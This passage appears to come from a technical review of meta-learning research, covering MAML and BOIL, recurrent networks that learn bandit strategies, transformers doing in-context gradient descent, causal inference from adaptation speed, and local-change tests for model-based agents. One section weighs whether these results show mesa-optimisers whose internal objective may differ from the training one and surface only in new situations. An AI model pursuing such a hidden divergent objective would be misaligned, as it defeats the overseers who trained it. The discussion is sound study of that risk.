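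They then added and subtracted the weights of adapted networks. Adding the weights for the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 6) and subtracting those for (2, 5) should give a network for (1, 6). With MAML starting weights, networks built this way also scored 1.00, without any training on the new pair. The method worked less well on some harder tasks, such as those where each symbol must appear an odd or even number of times. It failed when the combined networks came from different MAML starting points.

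The regular arrangement of the adapted weights is evidence that MAML organises the changes that learning makes. Tenenbaum and McCoy note that they have not established whether this arrangement causes the fast learning. The arrangement is also compatible with both hypotheses. They point out that, for the simplest tasks, the starting weights could already contain the alternating pattern, so only a small set of weights would need to change when the symbols do. That would be close to feature reuse. Weight changes confined to the output layer could also add and subtract as neatly as changes throughout the network.

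### The same adaptation curve from different mechanisms

Oh and colleagues tested their four-layer networks on miniImageNet before and after one step of adaptation. They tested them both with the head and without it, by comparing features. The table shows accuracy in per cent with five examples per class.

| Method | With head, before | With head, after | Features only, before | Features only, after |
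|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 20.0 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| ANIL | 20.1 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| BOIL | 20.0 | 66.5 | 32.0 | 64.6 |

With their heads in place, all three networks go from guessing to more than 60 per cent accuracy in a single step, so their adaptation curves would look almost the same. But the MAML and ANIL networks could already separate the new classes and only had to match them to the outputs, while the BOIL network started with poor features that became about as good as the others' in that step. A researcher therefore cannot tell rapid learning from feature reuse by the jump in accuracy.

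Freezing the body during adaptation distinguishes MAML from BOIL. In the experiments of Raghu and colleagues, it lowered MAML's accuracy by about 2 points at most. A BOIL network with a frozen body would stay at 20 per cent accuracy, because its head is also fixed, so nothing could change.

Freezing the whole body at once can still mislead, because it treats several layers as one. When a network trained with BOIL adapted, the representations changed mainly in the last of its four convolutional layers and stayed mostly the same in the first three. A researcher who saw accuracy collapse with the whole body frozen might conclude that the network had no reusable features, even though it was reusing those in the first three layers. Freezing only those three layers would reveal the mistake.

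## Learning with the weights fixed

A network meta-trained with a method such as MAML still has to change its weights to learn a new task. During in-context adaptation, the weights stay fixed and the activations carry the information about the new task, as when a language model picks up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. Since no optimiser is running, whatever does the learning must already be in the trained network. This kind of fast adaptation can therefore look like direct evidence that the network contains a learning algorithm.

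### Harlow's monkeys and a network with memory

In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow let monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The same object covered the food throughout a block of trials, while the two objects changed sides at random. Each new block used two new objects, so a monkey's first choice had to be a guess. But after practice with many pairs, the monkeys chose correctly from the second trial onwards.

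In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained LSTMs on a version of this task with photographs. The network received a reward of 1 for selecting one image and −1 for the other, and each block used the same pair for up to ten trials. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on photographs it had never seen. From the second trial of each block, it always selected the rewarded image, whichever one it had tried first. But training was unreliable. With the best settings, 43 per cent of runs with two stacked LSTMs reached this level, and 26 per cent of runs with one.

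A recurrent network can do this because its output depends on its hidden state as well as its current input:

yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the input at time *t*, yₜ is the output and sₜ is the hidden state. The weights determine the functions *f* and *g*, so freezing them fixes both functions but leaves the state free to change. A transformer has no such running state. At each step it uses attention to recompute the relevant information from the earlier inputs.

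In Harlow's task, the state only has to record which image to choose. A network that can recognise an image it has just seen needs only one more rule, which is to repeat a rewarded choice and otherwise switch. The network can learn in a single trial because slow training has already taught it everything else about the task.

### A bandit task, pull by pull

In a bandit task, the player repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine, each of which pays off with its own unknown probability. The player has to do more than remember one answer, because each turn is a choice between trying a neglected arm for information (exploring) and choosing the arm that seems best for reward (exploiting).

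In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on many randomly generated tasks of this kind. At every step, the network received its previous action and the resulting reward. It kept its hidden state throughout each task and started the next with a fresh one. The training objective was the total reward over all the pulls, so an early pull that earned nothing could still be worthwhile if it led to better choices later.

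Suppose there are two arms and six pulls, and every payoff probability is equally likely at the start. An ideal player only has to remember the wins and losses on each arm. Its estimate of an arm's payoff probability is (wins + 1) ÷ (pulls of that arm + 2). The table shows one possible game in which the player always makes the best choice.

| Pull | Arm | Result | A: wins, losses | B: wins, losses | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
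|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | A | Win | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A | Loss | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | Win | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | B | Win | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | B | Loss | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | B | Win | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

After the second pull, the two estimates are equal, but the player should switch to B. The player knows less about B, so it has more chance of turning out to be very good, and there are four pulls left to benefit from that. Trying B gives an expected 2.26 wins from those four pulls, compared with 2.20 for trying A again. After the loss on the fifth pull, the player should stay with B because it still has the higher estimate and, with only one pull left, new information has no further use.

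A trained network's hidden state is a list of activations (48 in Wang and colleagues' bandit experiments), none of them labelled as a count. The activations might encode the counts in any form, or the network might follow some cruder rule.

### How well the trained networks explore

Duan and colleagues compared their networks with bandit methods designed by people. Thompson sampling draws a random guess for each arm from the player's current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest guess. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it, and choosing the arm with the highest score is optimal under certain conditions. The table shows the average total reward.

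| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network can slightly outperform the Gittins index on short tasks because training fits it to the exact number of pulls, but it did clearly worse on the hardest task. To find out why, the researchers trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it then matched that method on new tasks. The architecture could therefore carry out a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found, so the original network's poor adaptation was evidence about its training rather than the limits of its architecture.

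To find out where the improvement came from, Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input. The network's performance fell to chance on every bandit task, so it had been learning from the rewards.

The learned strategy also exploits regularities in the training tasks. One experiment had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm paid 5. On the first pull, the eleventh arm pays an average of 0.55, while a random choice among the others pays an average of 1.4. But a player who starts with the eleventh arm can collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55, compared with 11 for searching the other arms one by one. The trained network learned to choose the eleventh arm first and then go straight to the arm that paid 5.

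Networks trained on pairs of arms whose payoff probabilities always added up to 1 did worse on pairs with independent probabilities than networks trained on independent pairs. The learned strategy could also adjust to conditions within an episode. When a standard model of trial-and-error learning was fitted to the network's choices, the best-fitting learning rate was higher in episodes where the payoff probabilities changed faster. The network's weights were frozen throughout, so this learning rate describes how strongly its choices responded to recent rewards.

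In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex works in a similar way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) describes how they used the idea to explain puzzling findings about the cortex and dopamine. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites later animal experiments by Hattori and colleagues that support the idea. In these experiments, learning across sessions depended on changes to synapses in one part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on the activity of its recurrent circuits.

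### The dispute over learned optimisers

In 2020, people working on AI safety disagreed about how much these results should change anyone's mind. Matthew Botvinick, who co-wrote the 2016 and 2018 papers, had described the effect in an interview as one learning algorithm giving rise to another. Some readers took this as evidence that ordinary training tends to produce mesa-optimisers.

The term "mesa-optimiser" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Its internal objective could differ from the one used in training, and the difference might only show up in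 new situations. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for ways to do so.

Those who saw the results as important evidence could point out that they required only a network with memory, training by reward, and a series of related tasks. Many future systems will probably have all three. The resulting strategies also differed from the training algorithm in how they explored and how fast they learned, and in one task the choices resembled planning. The network must use some compact procedure rather than a memorised choice for every situation. A two-armed task with 100 pulls has about 4.4 million possible combinations of wins and losses, while an LSTM with 48 units has only about 10,000 weights.

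The critics replied that the result was predictable. If a player can't see which arm is best, any good strategy has to depend on the results of earlier pulls. A network that plays bandits well uses past rewards for the same reason that a network that plays a video game well uses the ball's position. Anyone who expects reinforcement learning to find good strategies should expect this one. The critics accepted that it was reasonable to call this learning, but they objected to treating it as evidence of internal search, because the experiments had measured only behaviour.

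The six-pull game shows that good behaviour can require little search. Before a pull, a player could face any of 126 combinations of wins and losses. With a table listing the best arm for each, the player could play perfectly without evaluating any alternatives during the game. Filling in the table requires calculation, but in a trained network the optimiser could have done that work during training.

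Compact procedures don't have to search either. *Selection vs Control* gives the example of a guided missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world but probably steers by formula, whereas a chess program considers many moves and evaluates each one. According to *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, when developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, it is generally better to do most of the optimisation during training and leave the model with well-tuned heuristics. Chess and Go are exceptions, and developers built search into the best programs for them by hand.

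The likelihood ratio supports the critics on this point. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that bandit training produces internal search. The trained network then improves with its weights frozen, which has a probability of, say, 0.95 if it searches and 0.9 if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.06, which raises the researcher's estimate from 20 to 21 per cent. The results are much stronger evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can discover exploration strategies that rival those designed by experts, and they gave anyone who doubted this in 2016 good reason to reconsider.

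Hubinger and colleagues cite Duan and colleagues as showing that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms. But by Hubinger and colleagues' own definition, the bandit scores are not enough to show this, and a researcher would have to look inside the network.

### Comparing hidden states with an ideal learner

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) examined the inside of trained networks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained LSTMs on 14 tasks for which the best possible strategy is known. Ten tasks involved predicting the next observation in a random sequence, and the other four were two-armed bandits. On all 14, the networks behaved almost exactly like a Bayes-optimal agent, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts on them as well as possible.

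To compare the internal states, the researchers gave both agents the same inputs and trained a separate network to translate the LSTM's state into the ideal agent's state, which for a bandit amounts to the counts of wins and losses. They checked whether the translated state was close to the ideal agent's real state and whether it led to the same output. They also did this in the opposite direction.

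Translating the LSTM's states into the ideal agent's worked well, but states translated in the opposite direction often led to different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that this is because the LSTM's state holds unnecessary detail. For example, an ideal agent predicting coin flips ends up in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are the same. The LSTM may end up in two different states, and no translation of the single ideal state could then produce both.

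In the bandit tasks, the close match between states is not enough to show that training mattered, because the states of an untrained LSTM often matched the ideal agent's about as closely after translation as those of a trained one. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because a large random network tends to enter a different state for every history of inputs. Its state therefore preserves the whole history, and a translator with three hidden layers can compute the number of wins and losses from it. The evidence that training mattered is that the trained networks also gave the right outputs, and that the overall structure of the untrained networks did not resemble the ideal agent's.

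These results are good evidence that the trained networks keep track of roughly what a Bayesian agent would, but they do not show that the networks search internally. The ideal agent in the bandit tasks chose its arms from Gittins indices that the researchers had calculated in advance. A network could therefore match this agent in states and outputs without searching during the game.

### How attention can carry out a gradient step

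Researchers have compared the trained weights of simple transformers with an exact learning algorithm. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) studies linear regression, in which the network is given *N* examples of inputs xᵢ with answers yᵢ and has to predict the answer for a new input.

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value at each position. To update position *j*, it multiplies the query at *j* by the key at every position *i* to get a weight, then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Before adding, standard attention uses a function called softmax to turn the weights into positive numbers that sum to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues used linear attention, which leaves out this step.

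Take a linear model y = Wx that starts with the weights W₀. One step of gradient descent on the average squared error, with learning rate η, changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

To reproduce this step, the researchers put each example in a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ) and chose the attention weights as follows, with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix:

- Key and query matrices: W_K = W_Q = [I, 0; 0, 0], which keep x and discard y.
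- Value matrix: W_V = [0, 0; W₀, −I], which computes the error W₀xᵢ − yᵢ.
- Output matrix: P = (η/N)I, which scales the result.

The layer then adds the following to the y part of token *j*:

(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · xⱼ) = −ΔWxⱼ

The right-hand side is the negative of the change that the gradient step would make to the model's prediction for xⱼ. If the new input's token starts with −W₀x in place of an answer, it ends with −(W₀ + ΔW)x. Reversing the sign gives the updated model's prediction, although W₀ has not changed.

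Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the right rule is y = 2x, and the new input is 3. With W₀ = 0 and η = 0.2, the values are −2 and −4, and the products of keys and query are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The weighted sum is −2 × 3 − 4 × 6 = −30. Multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives −3, and reversing the sign gives a prediction of 3. One step of gradient descent gives the same prediction, because it changes the model's weight from 0 to 1.

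The layer also updates the examples, replacing each answer with the part the model does not yet explain. A second identical layer can then take another step.

| After layer | Remaining answer, example 1 | Remaining answer, example 2 | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

Further layers would bring the prediction closer to 6, the right answer.

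To test whether training leads a transformer to do this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, each with ten examples and ten input variables. The trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step, including on inputs of a different size from those in training. Its weights also matched the construction, apart from rescalings that leave the computation unchanged, and averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a layer that worked just as well. Training also produced a learning rate that suited the tasks. Transformers with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for how strongly the loss curves in different directions.

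*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) gives a more complicated construction, in which a chain of attention and feedforward layers carries out one gradient step. The paper's trained transformers performed like models trained by gradient descent, but equal performance is weaker evidence than matching weights, and von Oswald and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether training finds the weights of that construction.

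Even matching weights can have more than one description. With W₀ = 0, the prediction after one layer is

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

This is a sum of the known answers that gives more weight to examples whose inputs point in a similar direction to the new one. A researcher could call the same calculation a gradient step or a comparison with stored examples, much as the Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm at one level of description and different ones at another. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because these algorithms search through possible parameters. But a single attention layer evaluates a fixed formula and compares no alternatives, so it is at most a borderline case. Several layers that repeatedly reduce an error fit the definition of an optimiser better.

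### Whether language models do the same

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some set of transformer weights carries out gradient descent on a given task from the claim that ordinary language models do this when they learn from examples in a prompt. They argue that the earlier experiments support only the first claim, because researchers trained those transformers only on sequences of examples from the kind of task they later tested them on.

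They also argue that the weights of real models don't fit the construction. In the language model LLaMA-7B, it would require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. This objection is weaker than it sounds because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match, and a model could store x and y as mixtures of many activations. The same computation would then use matrices with few zeros.

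A better objection is that the output scale, η/N, depends on the number of examples, so a fixed matrix cannot hold the right value for prompts of every length. With no examples, the value would be infinite. However, a scale suited to typical prompts could give an approximate gradient step.

Shen and colleagues' other main argument concerns the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages their errors, so order makes no difference, but a language model's predictions do depend on the order of the examples in its prompt. They tested this by giving LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, and found that in-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to order. This rules out an exact equivalence between the two but not an approximate one, since the LSTMs of Mikulik and colleagues also seemed to keep unnecessary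 information about order and still behaved almost exactly like an ideal learner.

In further tests across datasets, models and numbers of examples, Shen and colleagues found that the two methods changed LLaMA-7B's predictions in different ways. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

More recent work restores the softmax, which brings it closer to real transformers. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the simple product xᵢ · x with a measure of similarity called a kernel. Softmax attention suggests an exponential kernel. In the worked example, when the new input is 3, the products for the inputs 2 and 1 are 6 and 3, so the input 2 counts twice as much as the input 1. With an exponential kernel, it counts about 20 times as much (e⁶ ÷ e³). The proposal still covers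 only how a model might learn a specific kind of task from examples, which is a small part of what a language model does with a prompt.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

A network can also improve from examples without learning a new task, just by identifying which of its training tasks the examples come from. Suppose it was trained only on y = 2x and y = −x. After one or two examples it can identify the rule and answer correctly from then on, so its learning curve rises steeply even though it learned both rules in training.

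An unfamiliar task can expose the difference. Give the network the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow y = 3x, and ask for the answer when *x* is 3. A network that only recognises tasks will choose the closest rule it knows, y = 2x, and answer 6. More examples won't help. A network that treats any slope as possible will move towards 9. If it assumes that slopes and errors are both normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1, its estimate of the slope is

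Σxᵢyᵢ ÷ (Σxᵢ² + 1) = 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5

and it answers 7.5.

Both networks could be following Bayes' rule, but the one that recognises tasks starts with a short list of possible rules, while the other starts with a continuous range. Calling a network Bayesian therefore does not settle whether it can learn anything new. Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of regression tasks they trained transformers on. With few training tasks, the transformers behaved as if those were the only ones possible. Once the number was large enough, they also solved new tasks, and their answers resembled those of a learner that considers every slope. Such a transformer departs from the ideal Bayesian strategy for its training tasks because it treats unseen tasks as possible.

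A network can succeed on new tasks without considering possibilities beyond its training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on only two bandit tasks, in which one arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. These networks also did well when the probabilities could take any values that added up to 1. In all these tasks, a win on one arm is evidence against the other, so the best strategy is to choose whichever arm the results favour so far. A network that could distinguish only the two training tasks would make the same choices. A convincing test of task learning needs new tasks, such as y = 3x, on which a network limited to its training tasks and one that considers a wider range should give different answers.

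Behaviour can also make it hard to distinguish Bayesian updating from gradient descent. In the example with the slope of 3, one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1/3 also gives an estimate of 2.5. With only the first example, (1, 3), the Bayesian estimate would be 1.5, while the gradient step would give 1. Varying the number and spread of the examples can therefore distinguish two specific procedures. But, as with addition on a clock, several algorithms could give the same answers every time.

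To identify the algorithm, an experimenter has to change intermediate results inside the network. In the two-layer example for y = 2x, the remaining answers after the first layer are 1 and 2. If the experimenter changes the 1 to 3 before the second layer runs, a network that takes gradient steps should predict 5.1 instead of 4.5. If the network had already recognised y = 2x from the original examples and no longer used them, its prediction would not change.

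## Separate parts for causes, predictions and goals

Many changes in the world are local. When a road closes, a driver has to learn one new fact, and the rest of the map is still correct. A network that stored what it had learned about each road in a separate part could adapt by changing only that part. If it used the same weights for many roads, training might have to change most of those weights, which could damage what it had learned about the other roads.

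Researchers call this kind of separation modularity. They have used quick adjustment to a local change as evidence that a network separates out a particular piece of knowledge, such as how a cause behaves, what reward a place offers, or which goal an agent is pursuing.

### Finding the cause from the speed of adaptation

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, applied the idea to pairs of variables, one of which causes the other. Rain makes people open umbrellas, but opening an umbrella does not make it rain. Records of the weather and of umbrellas generally can't reveal this, because there are two equally accurate ways to describe them:

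P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(A, B) = P(B) × P(A | B)

If A is rain and B is an open umbrella, the first line is the causal factorisation. It multiplies the probability of rain by the probability of an open umbrella in that weather. The second line multiplies the probability of an open umbrella by the probability of rain given that the umbrella is open.

The difference appears when the probability of rain changes. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days, and a man opens his umbrella on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones. If it starts to rain on half of all days, the causal factorisation needs one new number, the probability of rain. In the reverse factorisation, all three numbers change. The probability of an umbrella rises from 0.26 to 0.5, the probability of rain given an umbrella rises from 0.69 to 0.9, and the probability of rain given no umbrella rises from 0.03 to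 0.1.

The gap grows with the number of possible values. If A and B can each take ten values, P(A) has 9 free parameters, because the tenth probability follows from the others. P(B | A) has 9 for each of the ten values of A, or 90 in total. Both factorisations therefore have 99 parameters, but a change in P(A) alters only 9 in the causal factorisation and generally all 99 in the reverse one.

Bengio and colleagues proved that if a part of the model is already correct and the relationship it describes has not changed, its average gradient is zero, so training tends not to change it. They also argued that a learner with fewer parameters to change should need fewer examples. In 10,000 simulations with ten-valued variables, they changed the distribution of the cause and trained both models on the new data. The causal model improved faster. The difference was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples,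 and with enough data the two models became equally good.

To use this to find the cause, the researchers score each model by what is in effect its online code length on the new data. This equals −log L, where L is the product of the probabilities the model gave each example before training on it.

The method represents the current belief that A causes B as σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ), where γ is an adjustable number. After each short episode of adaptation, it changes γ to reduce

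R = −log[σ(γ) L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(B→A)]

The gradient of R with respect to γ is

σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), with Δ = log L(A→B) − log L(B→A)

Suppose the belief starts at 50 per cent, so γ is 0, and the causal model leads by Δ = 1 after the first episode. The gradient is 0.5 − 0.73 = −0.23. With a learning rate of 1, γ rises to 0.23 and the belief to 56 per cent. In simulations with 10 and 100 values per variable, the belief approached 100 per cent within 500 episodes.

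The belief can get close to 100 per cent even when the evidence is weak. Bengio and colleagues proved that γ moves towards whichever model has the higher average log L, even if the difference is tiny. If the reverse model adapted slightly faster on average, the method would become just as certain of the wrong answer.

The researchers also gave each factor its own parameters in both models, so the separation was in place from the start. Speed then helps to choose between two known ways of dividing up the knowledge, but fast adaptation doesn't show that an ordinary network has divided its knowledge in either way. In a further experiment, the learner saw only mixtures of A and B and also had to learn how to unmix them. It succeeded, but unmixing them only required finding a single angle of rotation.

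### When the reverse model is faster

The parameter count is an incomplete explanation, as Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. Standard results on the speed of gradient descent typically do not depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. For the models in question, after *T* training steps,

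expected error ≤ (δ/c + cB²) ÷ (2√T)

where δ is the squared distance between the starting parameters and the nearest correct ones, *c* sets the learning rate and B limits the size of the gradients. Only δ differs much between the causal and reverse models. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so a larger δ does not guarantee slower learning, but the two went together in the researchers' simulations.

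In the umbrella example, the count and the distance can disagree. Suppose the climate stays the same, but a new rule makes the man open his umbrella on 10 per cent of days whatever the weather. Le Priol and colleagues measure distance in the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, so with two possible values, each probability contributes half the squared change in its log odds.

| | Before | Wetter climate | Umbrella rule |
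|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: rain | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Causal: umbrella, if rainy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Causal: umbrella, if dry | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reverse: umbrella | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Reverse: rain, if umbrella | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Reverse: rain, if no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Squared distance, causal model | | 0.96 | 9.66 |
| Squared distance, reverse model | | 2.47 | 5.49 |

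After the umbrella rule, only one number has to change in the causal model, compared with three in the reverse model. But the causal model needs the larger change, because its one number is a probability that has to move all the way from 0.9 to 0.1.

Le Priol and colleagues proved that when the cause changes, the squared distance is at least K times as large for the reverse model as for the causal model, where K is the number of values each variable can take. When an intervention sets the effect independently of the cause, either model can be closer. The causal model is closer only if the effect's new distribution lies within a certain radius of a point that depends on the old probabilities.

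In simulations with 20 values, the researchers first generated the starting probabilities as Bengio and colleagues had. The causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reverse model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it adapted faster on average over an equal mix of changes. However, this way of generating the probabilities tends to make the effect's distribution more even than the cause's, so the direction can be inferred before any adaptation.

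When Le Priol and colleagues removed that clue, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. The errors after changes to the effect were so large that they hid the useful signal from changes to the cause. A researcher who wants to infer causal direction from adaptation speed therefore needs some reason to think that the changes mostly affect causes.

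### Modules for 10 or 20 variables

Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, extended the comparison to systems of 10 or 20 variables. Each model had a separate small network to predict each variable from others, and the models differed in which variables these networks took as input. In the causal model, each network took only the direct causes of its variable, in another only the direct effects, and in a third both. In the models the researchers call monolithic, each network took all the other variables.

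The researchers then set one variable to random values and fine-tuned each model on a few examples. The models with restricted inputs adapted much faster than the monolithic ones, but the causal model was only slightly faster than the others with restricted inputs. The speed may therefore have come more from having few inputs than from having the right causes. The monolithic models also had a separate network for every variable, so separate weights alone did not make them fast.

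The gradients during fine-tuning are more direct evidence of separation than the speed of adaptation. In the monolithic models, fine-tuning heavily changed many of the small networks, including those for variables the intervention had not affected. In the causal model, it mostly changed the network for the altered variable. With enough data, ordinary fine-tuning of the causal model made nearly the same changes as fine-tuning only that network.

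A network that predicts a variable from its effects can fail when someone interferes with those effects. Guessing the weather from umbrellas works until a rule changes when people carry them, and then the guess is wrong even though the weather has not changed. Before any fine-tuning, the models that used effects could fail badly at predicting the causes of the altered variable. Averaging over all variables hid this failure, and on that average the model that used both causes and effects did best.

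### A reward that changes in one place

An agent that learns from rewards can also keep its knowledge of what actions do separate from its knowledge of rewards. A model-based agent learns what each action leads to and what reward each place offers, then plans by working out the consequences of possible actions. A model-free agent learns directly how good each action is in each place, without predicting where it leads. If a reward changes, the model-based agent has to relearn one prediction and plan again, while the model-free agent has to correct its estimates everywhere.

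*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces local change adaptation (LoCA), a test based on this difference. The agent can finish at either of two end points, T1 and T2. At first, the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2. After the agent has learned this, the reward at T1 falls to 1, and the agent trains in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave. The researchers then test it from places it has not visited since the change, where it has to head for T2 to do well.

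Suppose a place is 10 steps from T1 and 20 from T2, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.97. At first, going to T1 from there is worth 4 × 0.97¹⁰ = 2.95, and going to T2 is worth 2 × 0.97²⁰ = 1.09. After the change, going to T1 is worth 0.74, so the agent should go to T2 instead. A model-free agent that has stored 2.95 as the value of going to T1 has had no experience that would correct it.

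In a small grid world, van Seijen and colleagues measured how much further training each method needed before its agent reliably went to T2. The table gives this amount, called regret, in thousands of steps for agents that learned the changed task from scratch and for agents that had gone through the earlier phases.

| Method | From nothing | After the local change |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free (Sarsa) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
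| Model-based, full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| Model-based, full planning, five times as many states | 33.0 | 0 |
| Model-based, one planning update per step | 10.3 | 1.7 |

The extra states in the third row differ only in an irrelevant detail, so the agent takes longer to learn its model. When trained from scratch, this agent learned about as slowly as the model-free one. Only their responses to the local change showed that one of them could plan. As in the earlier discussion of Bayes' rule, the test is informative because an agent without the structure is unlikely to adapt quickly.

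The researchers also tested MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model and had achieved top results on Atari games. On a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, MuZero did better after the local change than the model-free method, with a best regret of 2.2 compared with 7.3, but it did not adjust at once.

### Why agents with a model fail the test

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test and used it to find out what goes wrong. They counted an agent as adaptive if it came close to the best possible score both before and after the change. They began with three simple agents that all learned a model and did about equally well on the first task, but only one of them adapted.

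One of the two agents that failed planned only for its current location. After the change it was always near T1, so it never revised its estimates for anywhere else. The other used a model that predicted two steps ahead. Where an agent will be in two steps depends on what it does after the first, so the model's predictions reflected the agent's old habit of heading for T1. Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same weakness in a model that predicted five steps ahead. It learned faster from scratch than a one-step model (a regret of 34.5 compared with 43.0), but its regret after the local change was much higher (34.8 compared with 1.7). These agents had models, but they had not separated how the world works from how they used to behave.

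After the change, the model-free agent got more reward than the two agents whose plans had failed. It kept going to T1 and collecting 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Ranking the agents by reward alone would have suggested that the model-free one had adapted best.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn neural-network models from images, on a simulated arm that reaches for one of two targets. Both agents failed, and the researchers traced the failure to the memory of past experience that the agents use to train their models. When the memory kept everything, old records of the reward of 4 stopped the model from learning the new reward. When the researchers cleared the memory at the change, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else, because it was training only on experience from the area around T1.

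A simpler agent avoided this problem and adapted quickly on the car task. It used a linear model with sparse features, so learning about one place affected predictions for only a few others. When the researchers replaced the linear model with a neural network, the agent no longer adapted well.

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) changed only the memory. An ordinary memory discards its oldest records when it is full, but theirs discards the oldest records from the same neighbourhood as the new experience. This removes the outdated rewards at T1 and keeps the records of other places. They identified neighbours by training an extra network to give similar codes to states one action apart. They report that PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted substantially better with this memory.

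The model and planning method were the same as before, so the earlier failure was poor evidence that these agents could not plan. The result is also evidence that modularity is not the only explanation for quick adjustment, since a single network with shared weights can adapt to a local change if its training data stays accurate everywhere.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes an agent with separate models. The agent groups places by reward and gives each group its own memory and model. When it meets an unfamiliar reward, it clears that group's outdated records and trains only that group's model. In a version that uses fewer resources, the models share most of a network but have separate output parts. The researchers report that this version also allowed PlaNet and Dreamer to adapt, but they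 changed the memory and the model together, so the result does not show how much the separate weights contributed. They also divided the world by reward, which suits a test that changes a reward. Adapting to a change that affected several groups at once would probably be harder.

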